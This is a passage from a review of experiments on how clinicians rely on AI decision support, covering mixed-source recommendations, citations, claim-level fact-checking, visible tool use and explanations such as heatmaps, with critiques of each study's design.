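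Six participants later talked through scenario K with a researcher present. All six chose blue when they saw the model's predictions, but four went back to red after the warning about the training data, which hardly anyone had done in the main experiment. Hussain and colleagues suspect that being observed affected their choices. Six participants are too few to be sure, but explaining a decision aloud may have prompted them to weigh the warning against the predictions, which showing the two in separate panels had not.

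All participants saw the same layout, so no group read a merged paragraph, saw the model's output first, or saw different labels. The experiment shows that physicians can follow a model without much scrutiny when its output has its own panel, but it can't show whether they would do better or worse with blended text.

### What the invented data leave out

Simulated data let the researchers control exactly when the sources agreed. They took survival curves from a real myeloma trial, added random noise, and used the result as the trial panel. For the model panel, they moved the same curves up or down according to the patient's characteristics. The panels therefore agreed partly because they were built from the same curves. Participants couldn't have known this, so they could reasonably treat the model as separate evidence. But a real model could also take its baseline from a published trial,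 and clinicians who saw the two agree might then count the same evidence twice.

The treatments were called "red" and "blue", so physicians could not rely on what they knew about real drugs. In practice, a specialist might reject a prediction because it contradicts years of experience with a treatment. Participants had no such experience to draw on, so the experiment may overstate how readily specialists follow a model. They also had to choose one of the two treatments, whereas in practice a clinician could order another test or ask a colleague. Of the 284 physicians invited, only 32 took part. All were 40 or younger, 29 were still in training, and half were internal medicine residents rather than cancer specialists.

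### A trial that combined all four sources

The myeloma page had no generated text, but GutGPT, a system for patients with acute bleeding from the upper digestive tract, combines all four sources of a mixed-source recommendation. Rajashekar, Shin and colleagues tested it in simulated emergencies (*Human-Algorithmic Interaction Using a Large Language Model-Augmented Artificial Intelligence Clinical Decision Support*, 2024).

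GutGPT loads the patient's record automatically. A statistical model uses the record to predict whether the patient is at high risk of needing a hospital treatment, such as a transfusion, or dying within 30 days. The clinician can then type a question, which the software classifies as about risk or treatment. For a question about risk, the LLM writes a paragraph that gives the model's risk score and states whether it counts as "very low risk" under the American College of Gastroenterology guideline. For a question about treatment, the LLM uses retrieval-augmented generation to answer from the most relevant guideline passages and the patient's data.

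The answer about risk depends on a deliberately cautious threshold for "very low risk", set so that the model identifies 99% of high-risk patients. At that setting, the model correctly cleared only 33% of lower-risk patients at a second hospital. The other 67% would be labelled "not very low risk", although none of them went on to need hospital treatment. A clinician who reads only that phrase can't tell how often it applies to patients who could safely go home.

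Rajashekar and colleagues recruited 15 resident physicians and 16 medical students, who worked in 12 teams. Each team examined a mannequin while a gastroenterologist spoke as the patient. In three scenarios, the team decided whether to admit the patient, observe him or send him home. In two others, it managed his treatment. The researchers randomly assigned teams to one of two arms, separately for each type of scenario. Every team had internet access and an interactive dashboard showing the model's risk score and graphs of how the patient's data affected that score. Teams in one arm also had the GutGPT chatbot.

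Rajashekar and colleagues report how people used and experienced the tools, but not whether the teams made the right decisions, so their results can't show whether the chatbot improved reliance or made it worse. They conclude that adding the LLM made the system easier to use, and the interviews give this some support. Many participants found the chatbot familiar, while nine had difficulty interpreting the dashboard's graphs. The survey adds little, because only 22 participants answered it, its four statements were all positive, and participants were generally favourable whether or not they had the chatbot. The researchers say the numbers are too small for conclusive tests.

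The interviews are more informative about sources. The most common reason participants gave for distrusting the chatbot was that they did not know what data it was using, and some asked for citations. Several wasted time typing in laboratory results and vital signs that GutGPT had already loaded, apparently because they could not tell which parts of the record the answer would use. This could also be unsafe, because a typed value might differ from the one on file, and the reader of a merged answer would not know which the LLM had used.

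Participants also expected GutGPT to have a source it lacked. When they asked for the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score for this kind of bleeding, it typically replied that it could not calculate the score or just listed the components. Listing GutGPT's sources before the first question would have spared participants some frustration.

Nine medical students but only two resident physicians called the system very helpful or credited it with expertise. One student reported adopting its suggestions even when they conflicted with the student's own judgement. Half of the residents who led a team said that the system's recommendations had not affected their decisions. These are self-reports, and without data on correct and incorrect advice it's impossible to tell whether the student or the residents relied on the system more appropriately.

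Even with more participants, the trial would not isolate the effect of blending, because the chatbot both changed the format of the risk score and gave teams relevant guideline passages that the other arm had to find online. If teams using the chatbot had made better decisions, the passages could have been the reason. To test presentation alone, both arms would need the same score and passages, with one arm seeing them separately and the other in a single generated answer.

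The group has since enrolled more people. The registry entry, Yale University's *Artificial Intelligent Clinical Decision Support System Simulation Center Study for Technology Acceptance*, lists 106 participants and a completion date of December 2024. Rajashekar and colleagues had calculated that they needed 85 in each arm to detect a small to moderate effect on clinicians' acceptance of the technology, so the full trial may be too small for its main question. An earlier preliminary report, *Assessing the Usability of GutGPT* (Chan, You and colleagues, 2023), found mixed effects on acceptance. A conference abstract, *Impact of artificial intelligence systems for upper gastrointestinal bleeding on clinician trust* (2024), also focuses on acceptance.

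### When outcomes contradict the AI

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors who follow bad advice eventually notice that patients are not responding as predicted. They recruited doctors online to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient in turn, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

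The drug worked equally well in both groups, so the classification was of no use. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues define the correct rating as the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

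| | Labelled high sensitivity | Labelled low sensitivity | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: patients given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The doctors gave the drug more often to patients with the high-sensitivity label and believed that it worked better in them. In the first experiment, their average rating of the drug was almost exactly right for the low-sensitivity group and too high for the high-sensitivity group. Patients labelled low-sensitivity were still worse off, because they received an effective drug much less often. In the second experiment, the drug was useless, but the doctors on average rated it as fairly effective in both groups.

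The error may have persisted partly because the label affected which evidence the doctors saw. At the average rates in the first experiment, a doctor would treat about 27 of the 30 "high-sensitivity" patients and 17 of the 30 others. About 19 patients in the first group would then recover, compared with 14 in the second. A doctor who compared only the two groups' recovery rates would conclude that the AI was right, even though the difference arose because she had followed it. To discover the error, she would have to compare treated with untreated patients within each group, but she would have left only about three patients in the first group untreated.

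Consistent with this explanation, doctors who gave the drug to more "low-sensitivity" patients also rated it more effective in those patients (correlations of 0.40 and 0.57 in the two experiments). But the doctors may have given the drug more often because they already thought it worked.

In fairness to the doctors, 60 patients are not many. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, chance alone could easily produce a difference in recovery rates of up to about 28 percentage points. A doctor who started with some confidence in the classification could reasonably have kept part of it. Small numbers are a poorer excuse in the second experiment. There, chance could plausibly make a useless drug appear to raise recovery by up to about 40 points in the high-sensitivity group, but the doctors' average rating was 68. (Both figures are rough 95% limits based on the average treatment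 rates. They do not come from the paper.)

Vinas and colleagues also accept that the doctors may have deferred to the AI deliberately. The doctors knew nothing about the disease and were not told how the AI worked or whether anyone had validated it. Doctors have good reason to follow established classifications in ordinary practice. The researchers suspect that participants assumed the system was validated and would have paid more attention to the outcomes if it had carried a label such as "experimental", but did not test this.

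The study also does not show that the doctors deferred *because* the classification came from an AI, since no group saw the same categories without that label. The same researchers had found a similar pattern among members of the public in 2025, in experiments that did not explicitly describe the classification as AI-based. This suggests that a category can mislead people whatever its origin, although the two studies also had different participants. In the first experiment with doctors, neither their general attitude to AI nor their rating of this AI's reliability clearly predicted how often they gave the drug.

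The task was easier than clinical practice because each outcome appeared immediately and unambiguously, whereas a real patient may recover weeks later, in another clinic, or for unrelated reasons. It was also harder in some ways, because the doctors had no medical history to consult and saw results only one at a time. A running table of recoveries by label and treatment would have made the error much easier to spot. Hospitals could show clinicians a similar table for a real tool, although they would need to account for differences between patients who did and did not receive the treatment.

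### Earlier experiments on labels and wording

Several earlier experiments changed the label or wording of advice and kept other things more nearly constant. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it had the AI label, while physicians with less expertise in the task did not. Wrong advice made diagnoses less accurate under either label. Hussain and colleagues cite this work as evidence that perceived trustworthiness varies with training but may not affect reliance.

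In a mixed-source recommendation, naming the source may therefore change what clinicians think of a statement without helping them notice when it's wrong. However, the labels in the experiment identified only the type of adviser and gave physicians no value or date to check.

Adam and colleagues (2022) varied the wording of an AI's advice in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*. Participants, some of them clinicians, decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. The advice was biased, favouring the police more often when the person was African-American or Muslim. When the advice was worded as an instruction, participants' decisions became biased too. When it only flagged a risk of violence and left the decision to them, they kept to their original, unbiased judgement.

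Because of that result, Hussain and colleagues designed the myeloma experiment to show predicted outcomes instead of recommending a treatment, since prescriptive advice had biased decisions more. Most of their physicians still followed the model in the five scenarios described above. The two findings are compatible, since a direct recommendation to use blue might have persuaded even more of them. But descriptive wording does not stop a prediction from having a large influence. It may offer less protection when the prediction concerns survival, because a physician who believes that one treatment gives her patient a better chance already has a strong reason to choose it.

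The wording of the LLM's part of a mixed-source recommendation also matters. In the apixaban case, "2.5 mg twice daily is the appropriate dose" is prescriptive. A descriptive version would be that the record meets two of the label's three criteria, but neither wording would draw attention to the outdated weight.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran and colleagues (2023) asked intensive care doctors to choose drug doses with no advice, with information on what other doctors had prescribed, with an AI's suggestion, or with an AI's suggestion and a simple explanation of which patient data had mattered most. The AI's suggestions clearly changed the doses that doctors chose, but there was weaker evidence that information on their peers' prescriptions did. Adding an explanation did not increase the AI's influence. Doctors'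 opinions of how useful the explanations were did not predict whether the explanations had affected their prescriptions.

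## Experiments with citations and claim-by-claim evidence

A citation gives physicians a passage to check the advice against, whereas the "Patient Level" label on the myeloma page only identified a type of evidence. In an experiment with 46 dermatology physicians, accuracy rose after they saw an LLM's answers with the passages it cited. But physicians who had answered correctly usually abandoned their answer when they thought a citation supported the LLM's wrong one.

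### How CORA finds its citations

Chanda and colleagues built the system for this experiment, CORA (Citation-Oriented Retrieval Assistant). It answers dermatology questions and displays the passages behind each answer. It finds them in a loop:

1. An LLM chooses which collections to search and whether to split the question into two or three narrower ones.
2. A search returns the 50 passages closest in meaning to the query.
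3. The LLM assesses whether these passages contain enough to answer the question. If they don't, it lists what is missing, rewrites the query and searches again, for up to three rounds in total.
4. A ranking model picks the ten best passages. Another LLM answers from these and lists the ones it used.

The passages in the experiment came from 72 European guidelines and a dermatology textbook. The answering model was Llama 4 Scout, which a hospital could run on its own computers. It returned only the letter of a multiple-choice option, so physicians saw an answer and some passages but no generated explanation, which makes it easier to study citations on their own. CORA used only these passages and the LLM's answer, with no real patient record or risk model.

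Chanda and colleagues used only the questions for which the loop had found enough evidence, 45.5% of the full set. This selection favoured the system, and the citations would probably be less relevant for an arbitrary question in a clinic. On the selected questions, retrieval raised the accuracy of a weaker model, Gemma 3, from 76.9% to 85.5%, but made almost no difference to GPT-5 (92.7% and 93.0%).

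### Gains and losses among 46 physicians

The physicians came from 21 countries, and 20 of them had at least ten years of experience after residency. Each physician answered 16 questions, which gave 736 decisions. They first answered each question without CORA, then saw CORA's answer with its cited passages. They had to mark every passage "Supports" or "Does not support" before they could keep or change their own answer. Nobody told them that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

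Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. It improved for 37 physicians, stayed the same for eight and fell for one. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. RAIR was 64.3% and RSR was 64.6%, so the physicians neither followed CORA blindly nor ignored it.

The published counts also imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). Physicians would therefore have scored higher on average by copying every answer than they did by using their own judgement. More worryingly, the physician's initial answer and CORA's were both wrong in 44 decisions, and none of these ended with the right answer. RAIR and RSR leave out such cases, so neither ratio reflects that the citations never exposed an error the physician and CORA shared.

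Chanda and colleagues then split the contested decisions by whether the physician had marked at least one citation as supportive:

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician first wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician first right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

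When physicians saw no support for CORA's answer in the citations, they changed their own answer in 34% of cases where CORA was right and 8% where it was wrong. When they thought the citations supported CORA, the figures were 77% and 65%, so they were not much less likely to change their answer when CORA was wrong.

### How much a supportive citation was worth

CORA's answers were more likely to be right when physicians thought a citation supported them. Three physicians rated the citations for 192 questions, and Chanda and colleagues took the majority view. Their reported percentages imply that the majority saw a supportive citation for 143 of CORA's 168 right answers (85%) and 11 of its 24 wrong ones (46%). The likelihood ratio is about 1.9, so perceived support is fairly weak evidence that an answer is right.

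Even so, switching was usually the right choice. Of the 144 contested decisions in which a physician saw support, CORA was right in 121. Physicians abandoned 15 right answers but corrected 93 wrong ones. However, the same willingness to switch would do more harm with a system that was wrong more often, as in the invented example of displays A and B.

Chanda and colleagues think the danger comes from cited passages that are about the right disease or drug but lack the specific evidence needed to answer the question. Physicians did not reliably distinguish these from passages that support the answer. Citing one may be worse than citing nothing, because it makes the answer look verifiable.

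Their further claim that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer is too strong, because a guideline or the answer key may be out of date. The questions came from existing collections of examination questions, and with only 24 wrong answers among the 192 questions, a few errors in the key would noticeably change the results. In the apixaban case, too, a real entry in the patient's record supports the wrong dose.

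### Whether the citations caused the switching

The experiment can't establish that supportive citations made physicians abandon right answers, because the researchers did not decide who saw a supportive citation. The physicians rated support themselves after seeing CORA's answer. A physician already persuaded by the answer might read its citations generously, while one who was sure of her own answer might dismiss them. In instructions above each rating, the researchers asked physicians to judge support separately from whether the answer was correct, but people can't always separate the two.

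The sample is also small, with only 48 decisions in which the physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. The 95% confidence intervals for how often physicians kept the right answer are 17% to 53% with perceived support and 79% to 100% without it. These intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but the true difference could be much smaller or larger than 57 percentage points.

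No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 11.8-point gain in accuracy came from the citations. Physicians might have corrected just as many errors after seeing the answers alone, and some might have corrected a few by thinking again.

Chanda and colleagues also removed the names of the guidelines and the textbook, so that physicians would rate the text and not its publisher's reputation. This was reasonable for their purpose, but the experiment therefore did not test source attribution in its usual form. A famous name might make a weak passage more persuasive. It might also help a physician notice that a guideline is an old edition or covers a different group of patients.

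Conditions for checking were unusually good because software highlighted the sentences relevant to the question and physicians had to rate every passage before continuing. The effort of checking (c in the cost account) was therefore low. Physicians who abandoned right answers had seen the evidence and misjudged it, and a faster link to the evidence can't solve that problem. Chanda and colleagues suggest that future designs could require an explicit check before a physician revises an answer, but the physicians in their study already had to do something very similar.

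### When checking is optional

People mostly don't open citations unless they have to. The chatbot experiment by Ding and colleagues complements CORA because the researchers randomly assigned people to see zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant or random. They can therefore conclude that citations caused the rise in trust, though only among members of the public.

One citation raised trust about as much as five. This fits better with people taking the presence of a citation as a general sign of quality than with their weighing citations as evidence, since five relevant sources should usually count for more than one. Ding and colleagues suggest, however, that one well-chosen source may be enough. People who saw five citations were more likely to check at least one. Of the 197 participants who saw any citations, 83 checked at least one, even though they only had to hover over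 a number to see the web address.

The chatbot in this experiment wrote each answer first, and the software then searched Google for pages that matched it, so even the relevant citations were not the sources of the answers. Such a search also tends to find pages that agree with an answer, whether or not the answer is right.

A random citation is fairly easy to recognise because its address may point to a completely different subject. This may be why it earned less trust than a relevant one. The passages in CORA that are on topic but inconclusive are harder to detect, and there is no reason to expect readers who can reject an absurd citation to reject a plausible one too.

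People can be more likely to check evidence voluntarily when checking is the task itself. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), non-experts used advice from an AI system to judge whether claims were true, and could easily inspect the underlying evidence. They consistently used the evidence to check the advice, but did so less often when the system also gave an explanation in ordinary language. Mixed-source recommendations often place a fluent paragraph beside their links, which could reduce how often clinicians check those links.

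### Checking advice one claim at a time

When citations come at the end of a paragraph, the reader has to work out which statement each one supports. A claim-level link connects a single statement to the exact passage or value said to support it. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that creates such links and also tries to correct errors. An "atomic fact" is the smallest statement that can stand alone and be verified, such as "Trastuzumab is indicated for HER2-positive breast cancer".

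An LLM first answers a question from guideline passages, then splits the answer into single-claim statements, usually about seven. For each statement, the software retrieves the seven closest guideline passages, and the LLM uses them to label the statement true or false. The LLM rewrites the false statements and checks them again, up to three times, before putting the corrected statements back into the answer. Searching again for each statement matters because the passages that best answer the overall question may not mention every detail in the answer.

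Human experts then assessed the labels and the corrected answers on four sets of questions. The tumour board cases came from meetings where specialists discuss how to treat real cancer patients.

| Question set | False statements caught | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used to develop the method (50) | 78% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer (60) | 47% | 10% | 0% |
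| Tumour board cases (40) | 46% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology (65) | 52% | 7.7% | 3% |

More answers improved than got worse in every set. Answers improved in half of the tumour board cases, which is the most impressive result and the closest to clinical practice, but it relies on the ratings of one scientist supervised by a physician. The checker missed about half of the false statements outside the questions used for development.

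Suppose 10 of 100 statements are false, and a checker catches 46% of the false ones and wrongly flags 1% of the true ones. Roughly 95 statements pass, of which about five are false. The error rate falls from 10% to a little under 6% among the statements that pass, but each remaining error is now marked as approved. If clinicians take that mark to mean that a statement needs no further checking, they may miss errors they would have caught in unchecked text.

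A claim-level link can also lead to the wrong passage. In an earlier preprint of the work, *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking* (2025), the best linking method ranked the correct guideline passage first for 75% of statements and in the top three for 91.9%. With only one link per statement, about a quarter of the links would therefore be wrong. Showing three passages would usually include the correct one, but would triple the reading. The whole process also used about ten times as much generated and processed text as the original answer, which makes it slower and more expensive.

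The checker also isn't independent of the writer, because in the main tests the same LLM, GPT-4o, wrote the answers and judged the statements. New passages can correct mistakes caused by poor retrieval, but if the LLM misinterprets a guideline when writing, it may misinterpret it again when checking.

### Why every claim could pass and the dose still be wrong

Mixed-source advice poses a further problem for this method, because guidelines don't contain details such as an individual patient's weight. A checker that relied on guidelines alone might reject every statement about the patient. To avoid this, Vladika and colleagues also let the checker compare statements with the user's question, so that a detail in the question can support the same detail in the answer.

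In the apixaban case, the checker would confirm the error. If the software included the recorded weight of 58 kg in the question, the checker would match the statement to that figure and mark it true. It would also mark the dosing rule true, because the rule matches the drug's official label. The clinician would see a list of verified statements leading to half the correct dose.

Splitting the text into claims may also hide how they depend on one another. A checker could mark both the bleeding score and the dosing rule as true, and would miss that the paragraph wrongly connects them unless it treated "high bleeding risk supports the lower dose" as a separate claim. Vladika and colleagues tested questions about guidelines and cancer cases, not combinations of a rule, a risk score and a dated record, so their results don't show how often a checker would miss such errors.

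### A trial in which claim-level links raised trust

Several of the same researchers worked on a 2026 randomised trial that tested how clinicians respond to this kind of display. Adams, Marx and colleagues compared atomic fact-checking, which links each claim in a treatment recommendation to guideline documents, with more traditional ways of making AI advice transparent. The 356 clinicians gave 7,476 trust ratings, an average of 21 each.

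With atomic fact-checking, which links individual claims to evidence, the proportion of clinicians who expressed trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5%. The average rating rose by 0.94 standard deviations, a large effect, while traditional methods raised trust by 0.25 to 0.50 standard deviations over the baseline. Clinicians therefore seem to value claim-level links considerably more than the usual alternatives.

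But Adams and colleagues set out to study trust, and their main result is about trust. Clinicians with the same overall trust rate can differ greatly in judgement. Suppose a system gives 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and a clinician trusts 66. She might trust 66 right ones and no wrong ones, or 46 right ones and all 20 wrong ones.

If all the advice was correct, more trust was appropriate, but clinicians might have trusted wrong advice just as much. If some of it was wrong, the overall rise in trust could include both better and worse judgements. The trial is strong evidence that claim-level links make advice more credible to clinicians, but without results on their decisions about right and wrong advice, it can't show whether the links help them judge it.

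### Visible tool use

Some LLMs can search the literature, analyse images or use clinical calculators while they work on a question. Displaying these steps is another way to show where advice came from. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked three US physicians to evaluate answers to 315 cases that included medical images. The answers came from OpenAI's o3 with visible tool use, o3 without tools, and GPT-4o, an older model that gave answers without reasoning steps.

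One case concerned a woman with a very fast heart rhythm and poorly controlled asthma. Without tools, o3 recommended adenosine, the standard treatment. With tools, it looked up the drug's safety in asthma, found a guideline that warned against it, and recommended verapamil instead. A physician who saw these steps could tell which fact about the patient had changed the advice and which source supported the change.

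Physicians preferred the reasoning of the version with tools in 265 cases (84.1%). The most common main reason was cited literature or guidelines (119 cases), while calculators were the main reason in only 11. Physicians who rejected the reasoning mostly did so because the model had repeated searches without making progress (21 of 50 cases) or had misapplied evidence (15). In four cases, the tools gave conflicting results and the model didn't resolve the conflict, for example when a calculator indicated high risk but a guideline favoured conservative treatment. These four cases are the study's closest examples of conflict within a mixed-source recommendation.

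The physicians also ranked the final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. They ranked the version with tools first in 154 cases, but its answer was wrong in 49 of these. Yan and colleagues count these 49 as overreliance, out of 205 wrong answers (23.9%). For the version without tools, the physicians ranked 67 wrong answers first (27.4%). The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

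These percentages are hard to interpret because the physicians had to rank the answers. If all three were wrong, one still had to come first, even if the physician would never have followed it. This could have happened in many cases, since o3 was right in only 34.9% of cases with tools and about 22% without them. Ranking also distorts the measure of undue distrust. Yan and colleagues counted 37 cases in which the version without tools was right but physicians did not rank it first. But if both versions were right, only one could come first.

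The study doesn't isolate the effect of showing physicians the steps behind an answer. Access to tools changed the answers as well as the display, so physicians may have preferred the tool-using version partly because its answers were better. A clearer test would show them the same answer with and without the steps that produced it. The physicians also never made their own decision before seeing the advice, and three physicians are too few to represent clinicians in general.

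### How often citations support the advice

Whether a citation should reassure clinicians depends on how often citations support the text beside them. Chanda and colleagues cite an audit by Wu and colleagues (2025), *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, as evidence that LLM citations often fail to support medical claims and sometimes contradict them.

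Physicians judged 60.6% of the sources that CORA cited to be supportive, although 80.2% of answers had at least one supportive source. A display that only guarantees a citation for every answer would therefore include many citations that don't support the answer. An unsupportive passage may still give useful background, but a reader who opens just one of several links could easily choose an unsupportive one.

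Physicians' ratings are an imperfect measure of whether a citation supports an answer. Physicians agreed only moderately, at best, about individual citations, and a majority saw support for 11 of CORA's 24 wrong answers. An audit that relies on such ratings may therefore overestimate how often citations support answers. A stricter audit would ask experts to work out the answer from the cited passage alone, before they see the system's recommendation.

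Advice could score perfectly on such an audit and still contain the apixaban error, so an audit for mixed-source advice would also have to check whether the source applies to this patient today.

### Reconciling the results

Links seem to both help and mislead because they make people more willing to accept advice that appears to have evidence behind it. When most of the advice is right, this willingness corrects more errors than it causes. In the CORA experiment, physicians made nearly five times as many helpful changes as harmful ones. The increases in trust that Ding, Adams and their colleagues found are compatible with better decisions, but would also be compatible with worse ones if more of the advice were wrong.

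*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly reports that, in earlier research, almost every type of explanation influenced how much weight clinicians gave AI advice, without necessarily improving their ability to tell right advice from wrong. In contested cases, physicians using CORA distinguished between the two to some extent, adopting 64% of its right answers and 35% of its wrong ones. Without a comparison group, it's unclear whether this was due to the citations or to their own knowledge of dermatology.

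Poor retrieval could explain the harmful cases, and better retrieval would help if it found passages that settle the question instead of ones that merely share its topic. Citations would then be a more reliable sign that the advice is right, and clinicians would be justified in relying on them more. But the remaining errors would be harder to catch, because the evidence cited for them would look just as good. Whether patients benefited overall would depend on how much rarer the errors became.

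### An experiment that could separate the effects

Chanda and colleagues propose to vary the correctness of the advice and the quality of the citations separately. Right and wrong recommendations would each appear with no citation, evidence that truly supports them, evidence that only matches the topic, and evidence that contradicts them. By their own argument, no evidence could truly support wrong advice, which would leave that combination empty. A mixed-source recommendation can supply it by citing an authentic but outdated source.

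The table adapts their design to the apixaban rule. Both patients are 81-year-old women with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation and a creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL. The case notes give today's weight, so a careful physician can always work out the right dose.

| Evidence shown with the advice "2.5 mg" | Advice is right: patient weighs 58 kg today | Advice is wrong: patient weighs 66 kg today |
|---|---|---|
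| None | Advice alone | Advice alone |
| Supports the advice | Dosing rule and today's weight, 58 kg | Dosing rule and an old weight, 58 kg |
| Matches the topic only | Passage on how apixaban prevents strokes | Passage on how apixaban prevents strokes |
| Contradicts the advice | Dosing rule and an old weight, 66 kg | Dosing rule and today's weight, 66 kg |

Physicians would answer before and after seeing the advice, and researchers would randomly assign the evidence shown with it. If physicians accepted wrong advice more often with a passage about strokes than with no citation, the mere presence of a citation would be harmful. If the passage made no difference, the pattern in the CORA experiment would more likely reflect generous ratings by physicians who had already changed their minds. The old weights would test whether physicians notice that genuine evidence no longer applies, which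 CORA could not do. Researchers could show half of the physicians the date of the weight to find out whether it helps.

Another group should answer twice without advice, to measure the effect of thinking again. Some physicians should be free to ignore the citations, because compulsory ratings may make people read more carefully than they would in a clinic. The results should include cases in which a physician's first answer was wrong in the same way as the advice, since no physician who shared CORA's error corrected it after seeing the citations.

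To detect a fall in RSR from 80% to 65% with 80% power and a 5% significance level, such an experiment would need, for each type of evidence, about 135 decisions in which the physician was initially right and the advice was wrong. Only 48 of the 736 CORA decisions were of this kind. At that rate, the experiment would need more than 2,000 decisions for each type of evidence.

Researchers could reduce this number by making more of the advice wrong. If 30% of it were wrong and physicians were right 70% of the time on their own, about 640 decisions for each type of evidence would be enough. With 16 questions per physician, the four types would need about 160 physicians, or somewhat more, since answers from the same person tend to be similar. But physicians who saw that many errors might become suspicious of all the advice and resist wrong recommendations better than they would with a system that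 is usually right.

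## Experiments with explanations

Unlike a citation, which gives clinicians evidence from outside the system, an explanation is meant to show how the system reached its advice, so that clinicians can reject advice based on bad reasons. The evidence that this works is mixed. In the abstract of their review, Jackson and colleagues state that explanations increased clinicians' trust but could also increase trust in incorrect recommendations. The studies they reviewed disagree more than this summary suggests.

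The review included 45 studies from 5,850 records, and 19 of the studies examined explanations. Ten of the 19 measured trust or a related attitude, and 13 measured performance.

| | Higher with explanations | No effect | Lower with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and related attitudes (10 studies) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Performance (13 studies) | 5 | 6 | 2 |

The claim that explanations increased trust is therefore based on four of the ten studies. Lower trust can also be a good result. In two of the three studies where trust fell, it fell when the explanation accompanied wrong advice.

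Three studies found that explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice, and two of these were also among the five in which explanations improved performance. Both can happen when most of the advice is right. The counts are only a rough guide, because Jackson and colleagues included anything that researchers described as explaining, supporting or clarifying an AI's decision, so the 19 studies tested very different displays.

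### Four forms of explanation

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its output, even if the output is wrong or the reason for it is terrible. An unfaithful explanation may still sound sensible. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) distinguishes models that people can read directly, such as decision trees, from complex models that need a second method to explain them afterwards. The second method only approximates the model, so its explanations may be inaccurate.

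Heatmaps colour the regions of an image that most affected a prediction. Grad-CAM, a common method, uses signals inside the model to estimate how much each area raised the score for the predicted diagnosis. The heatmap shows roughly which areas mattered but not what the model detected there. Another method, LIME, hides parts of the image, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simpler model to those changes. Hildt describes a study in which LIME highlighted partly different areas for three networks that detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The networks may have used different areas, or LIME may have approximated the networks badly, and a clinician looking at one coloured scan couldn't tell which.

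Lists of contributing variables can be exact if the model is simple. In a risk score that adds up weighted values, the contribution of each variable is

contribution = weight of the variable × (patient's value − average value)

and the contributions add up to the difference between this patient's score and the average. For a complex model, methods such as SHAP and LIME have to divide the credit between variables that may act together. Suppose a model adds 10 points of risk only if a patient is both over 80 and under 60 kg. Compared with a patient who is neither, SHAP would credit 5 points to age and 5 to weight. A clinician who knows that the recorded weight is out of date might take off 5 points, but the model itself would take off all 10.

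Similar cases are usually found by searching for stored images that the model represents in much the same way as the patient's image. The cases are real, but the model may not have reached its prediction by comparing the patient's image with them. The experiments in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used only similar images that shared the diagnosis the AI had predicted. If the AI mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, participants would see only melanomas, even if the collection contained harmless moles that looked just as much like the patient's.

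Explanations generated by an LLM can be the least faithful kind, because the LLM may not have contributed to the decision. In the same experiments, an image model made the diagnosis and GPT-4V, an LLM that can also process images, wrote reasons for it. Such text may describe the image accurately without explaining how the image model reached its diagnosis.

Written explanations can reflect the model's reasoning more closely than this. The system in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) first predicts whether a skin lesion has each of several characteristics of melanoma, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. Its written explanation lists the characteristics it found, which are the actual basis of the diagnosis. A clinician can look for them in the image, although the explanation doesn't show how the system detected each one.

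### Heatmaps and a deliberately biased model

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published a trial in JAMA that tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a bad model. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes how 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants used written cases to diagnose the cause of patients' acute respiratory failure. For each patient, an AI model rated whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the areas of the chest X-ray that the model had used.

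The researchers had deliberately trained some of the models to be biased. One of them predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Its heatmap highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is common at that age. Without any AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports how this changed with each model:

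| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

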